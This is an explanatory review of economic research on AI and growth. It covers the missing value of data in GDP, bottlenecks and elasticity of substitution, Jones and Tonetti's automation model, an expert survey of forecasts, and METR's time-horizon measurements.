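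The paper's results imply even less missing growth than the example. Bhutani and colleagues found that the flow of new data roughly doubled over two decades but that its value stayed near 1.5% of GDP. Each addition to a firm's data improves its forecasts by less than the one before, because forecast errors cannot fall below zero, and larger stocks of data also depreciate faster. On these estimates, leaving data out of GDP explains essentially none of the productivity slowdown. They cite an earlier study by Chad Syverson, which similarly found that the unmeasured value of digital services would have to be implausibly large to account for the slowdown.

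The missing value can, however, distort growth figures for single years. If it fell from 1.5% of GDP to almost nothing in 2020, true growth that year was more than a percentage point lower than the official figure, and the recovery was correspondingly stronger. But the discussants trust the estimates least for 2008 and 2020.

### Where AI comes in

Three other papers in volume 41 are less closely related to AI, automation and growth. One is the study of quantitative easing. Another, *The Postpandemic US Immigration Surge* (Cheremukhin, Hur and colleagues, 2026), examines immigration and inflation and has no classification code for innovation or growth. The third, judging by the title of a *Comment on "Falling Dominoes?"* (2026), is about trade cooperation after the United States abandons free trade.

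Bhutani and colleagues discuss AI mainly as a reason to care about data. They describe it as a prediction technology that relies on data, a view they take from *Prediction Machines* by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Their method cannot separate AI from data. They count it as more data when better software produces a more accurate forecast from the same records, and as a higher value per unit of data when AI helps a firm earn more from a forecast of given accuracy. They leave automation to future research, and their sample ends in 2022, before most firms had begun to use generative AI.

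The discussants say little about AI directly. Fernald mentions it only in a joke about whether "data" is a plural noun, on which he consulted Anthropic's model Claude. He stresses that data are worth far more to a company like Google as the basis of its products than for predicting its revenue, and the paper does not try to measure their value as the basis of products. Papanikolaou gives an example closer to current uses of AI. The payments company Klarna trains customer-service agents on its data to save labour, and he sees no obvious reason why firms that do this should also forecast their sales well.

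The model also implies that the maximum gain from better prediction is small. With the paper's parameters, an AI system that eliminated all of the median firm's remaining errors about persistent conditions would raise its gross profit by about 1% if its capital stayed the same. Any larger effect of AI on growth would have to come from uses that the paper leaves out, such as automating work or speeding up research.

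## What these papers imply for forecasts of transformative AI

The Annual's two papers help to show what a forecast of AI's effect on growth has to assume, though neither makes such a forecast. A forecaster has to judge how far the tasks AI does well can make up for those it does badly, how many industries it improves, and whether GDP would show the gains. *Bottlenecks* bears on how widely progress spreads, and *The Missing Value of Data* on what GDP leaves out. Neither paper estimates how easily one task can replace another. Acemoglu and colleagues assume an elasticity of one between production inputs, which implies that an unlimited supply of any one input would make total output unlimited too. Anyone who argues that bottlenecks will cap the gains from AI needs an elasticity below one, and the evidence for that comes from outside the Annual.

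### What an unlimited supply of some tasks would add

Suppose AI can do some of the economy's tasks but not the rest. Let *A* be the output of the tasks it can do and *B* the output of the others, both starting at 1, and let *s* be the share of all costs that goes on the AI tasks at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output *Y* follows

1/*Y* = *s*/*A* + (1 − *s*)/*B*

This is the drug laboratory's formula with unequal weights. If AI makes *A* unlimited and *B* stays at 1, the term *s*/*A* falls to zero and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Output would double if the unlimited tasks made up half of all costs, and would rise tenfold if they made up nine tenths.

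Most of the gains come when automation is nearly complete. Going from no automation to 10% raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from five times its original level to ten times. Bottlenecks therefore limit output far more under partial automation than under near-complete automation, and a forecast depends heavily on which tasks people still do at the end.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a paper separate from the Annual, gives the formula for any elasticity σ below one: output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). This formula produces the multiples below.

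| Cost share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The row for one third is their rough case for all cognitive work, assuming that such work earns half of all labour income. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which gives a gain of only 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, also reports a gain of 19%, taken from an essay by Jones in that journal. Jones's figure is for AI that replaces half of all inputs, and the formula gives the same result at an elasticity of 0.2.

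The evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is decent but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by moving a task from workers to machines. They also note that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even as computers became much more powerful. If the elasticity were above one, cheaper computing should have raised that share. None of this evidence covers a thousandfold increase in the supply of most tasks, and a constant elasticity over that range is only a convenient assumption.

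The formula also understates the gain in one respect, because it holds all other inputs fixed. If AI took over cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to the remaining human tasks. If they all did, and were as productive there as the people already doing those tasks, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth in the early years.

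### Jones and Tonetti's model of automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, use "weak link" for what Acemoglu and colleagues call a bottleneck. In their model, capital or labour can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when they cost the same as workers, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people.

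The March 2026 draft puts that difference at at least 3.6 percentage points a year for US private business since 1950. If firms had been unable to automate more tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have occurred.

To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, and no statistical agency records that. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the estimated advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their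 results and warned that the numbers could change.

To project future growth, the paper adds research to its model. Research uses part of the economy's output to produce ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. In the slow version of the model, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve.

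The January draft's headline result was output 4% above its previous path by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March draft's slow version, those figures are about 3% and 13%, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast version, growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, shows newer simulations in which output in the slow version is about 15% above its previous path by 2060 and growth in the fast version is 13% by 2040. The authors regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

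Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising far above the 2% a year long seen in US income per person. If people must always do some small part, such as 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. Almost all income then goes to labour, because only labour is still scarce. In the middle scenario, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and capital keeps a little over a third of income.

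In the slow version, these three futures look the same for about 75 years. In a February talk, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the authors saw this delay as time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk. In the fast version, the futures separate much sooner, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is not a forecast, because the model leaves out land, energy and raw materials, which would become the bottlenecks.

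For the middle scenario, the authors give a rough measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

feedback ≈ (growth of human productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

Growth explodes if this number is one or more. The slow version has human productivity growth of 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7% and initial GDP growth of 3%, which gives 0.98. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, the number is 2.1. By this approximation, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.75% would make growth eventually explode even in the slow version, and estimates from a chatbot are far less precise than that. The timing is less sensitive to such small differences, since growth accelerates very slowly when the number is close to one.

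### The case that automation will be faster

The main criticism of the model is that it bases the speed of change on the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticised the January draft for treating all ideas as a single stock that improves every task at once. Firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether markets direct research this way, which matters a great deal because a bottleneck that attracts most of the research may not last long. With a single stock of ideas, the model also cannot represent AI research speeding up AI research in particular.

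Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a form of labour that grows with investment instead of population. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a digital worker is capital that does a task, so this objection is mostly about how quickly such capital improves and multiplies. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building the models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, cites what may be one such model, in which innovations are linked and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

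*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post by Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of 30% or more by 2040, against 13% in the model's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of this gap to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this by about 2030, whereas the slow version of the model implies the 2040s or later. He objects that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. He still expects bottlenecks after 2030, but mostly in things like energy. Once human labour is no longer the scarce input, he argues, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering much.

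That position is coherent, but it requires automation to speed up enormously. In the March draft, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with 4% a year in the computer industry. Even if AI could do the work by then, someone would still have to build the robots and the power stations. Bayesian Investor expects that the model would produce his growth rates with his assumptions, but he doesn't report having run it with them.

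The fast version in the March draft partly answers Coey's complaint because it allows AI to depart from the economy-wide pattern, but its speed is still based on old data from one industry. Jones defends slow change mostly with historical examples. In his slides, he notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for them. In the abstract of the essay, he accepts that automating intelligence could well make growth accelerate, but argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

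### Why experts disagree

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that scepticism about AI itself is mostly not why economists forecast modest growth. They asked people to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first according to their own expectations and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can replace every freelance software engineer, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

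The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public, conducted between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance of moderate AI progress and a 14% chance of rapid progress. Yet the median forecast in every group was that GDP would grow 2.5% a year, only a little above official projections.

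Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the median across the expert groups was about 4%. An extra percentage point would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050, but it is far from explosive growth. The economists' 80% range for the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, which excludes the growth of nearly 10% that Jones and Tonetti's fast version reaches by 2040. The economists who expected little change pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of chips and electricity. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

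Karger and colleagues then split the variance in the forecasts into differences between scenarios and differences among people imagining the same scenario. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variance was between scenarios. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it was coming. The elasticity and the speed of adoption are relevant to this disagreement, though the survey included no direct questions about either.

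The 5.2% probably understates how much AI progress matters to the disagreement. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two people who imagine the same AI in 2030 can expect very different AI in 2050, and the survey would count that difference as a disagreement about economic effects.

### What the evidence from 2026 can test

AI's abilities have improved quickly since the survey closed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace it would pass a 40-hour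 working week in about two months. In the survey's moderate scenario for 2030, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of that length, but it has to do them as cheaply and reliably as people, a much higher standard than succeeding half the time.

This evidence about the automation rate suggests that 1.7% a year is far too low for programming, and probably for other work done on a computer. It cannot test the elasticity, and it has little bearing on nursing or electrical wiring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Because software is such a small part of GDP, even automating it completely would be compatible with the slow version of the model. The effects would be larger if AI automated research across many fields, or if what works for software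 also worked for robots.

Productivity statistics come closer to measuring how far the gains have spread. According to Syverson's figures, US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were not yet visible in the national data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he concluded that the gains were starting to appear.

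AI probably didn't cause the whole increase of 0.7 points. The acceleration began before most firms used generative AI, and part of it may reflect investment in data centres and other equipment. The 2010s were also a weak decade to compare with. Growth of 2.2% is close to the 2% a year at which US income per person has grown for 150 years, though the two measures differ. If AI did cause the whole increase, output per hour would be about 3% above its old path after little more than four years. Jones and Tonetti's slow version takes until 2040 to produce a gain of that size.

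Measurement errors matter much more for the slow version than for the fast one. In the slow version, the gain by 2040 is only 3%. Missing data, worth 1.5% of GDP or 0.5% on Fernald's figure, could hide a good part of that gain if the gap opened up over the same years. In the fast version, income in 2040 is about 2.4 times its old trend, which is too large a difference for any plausible error of this kind to hide. GDP could still miss other large benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more to them than faster growth.

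A few years of ordinary productivity growth could reflect either slow adoption or strong complementarity, so it would not show which assumption was right. The share of national income that goes to AI would be more informative. If tasks are complements, that share should eventually fall as AI gets cheaper, unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this. It may take years to find out, since the share going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s before it began to fall.
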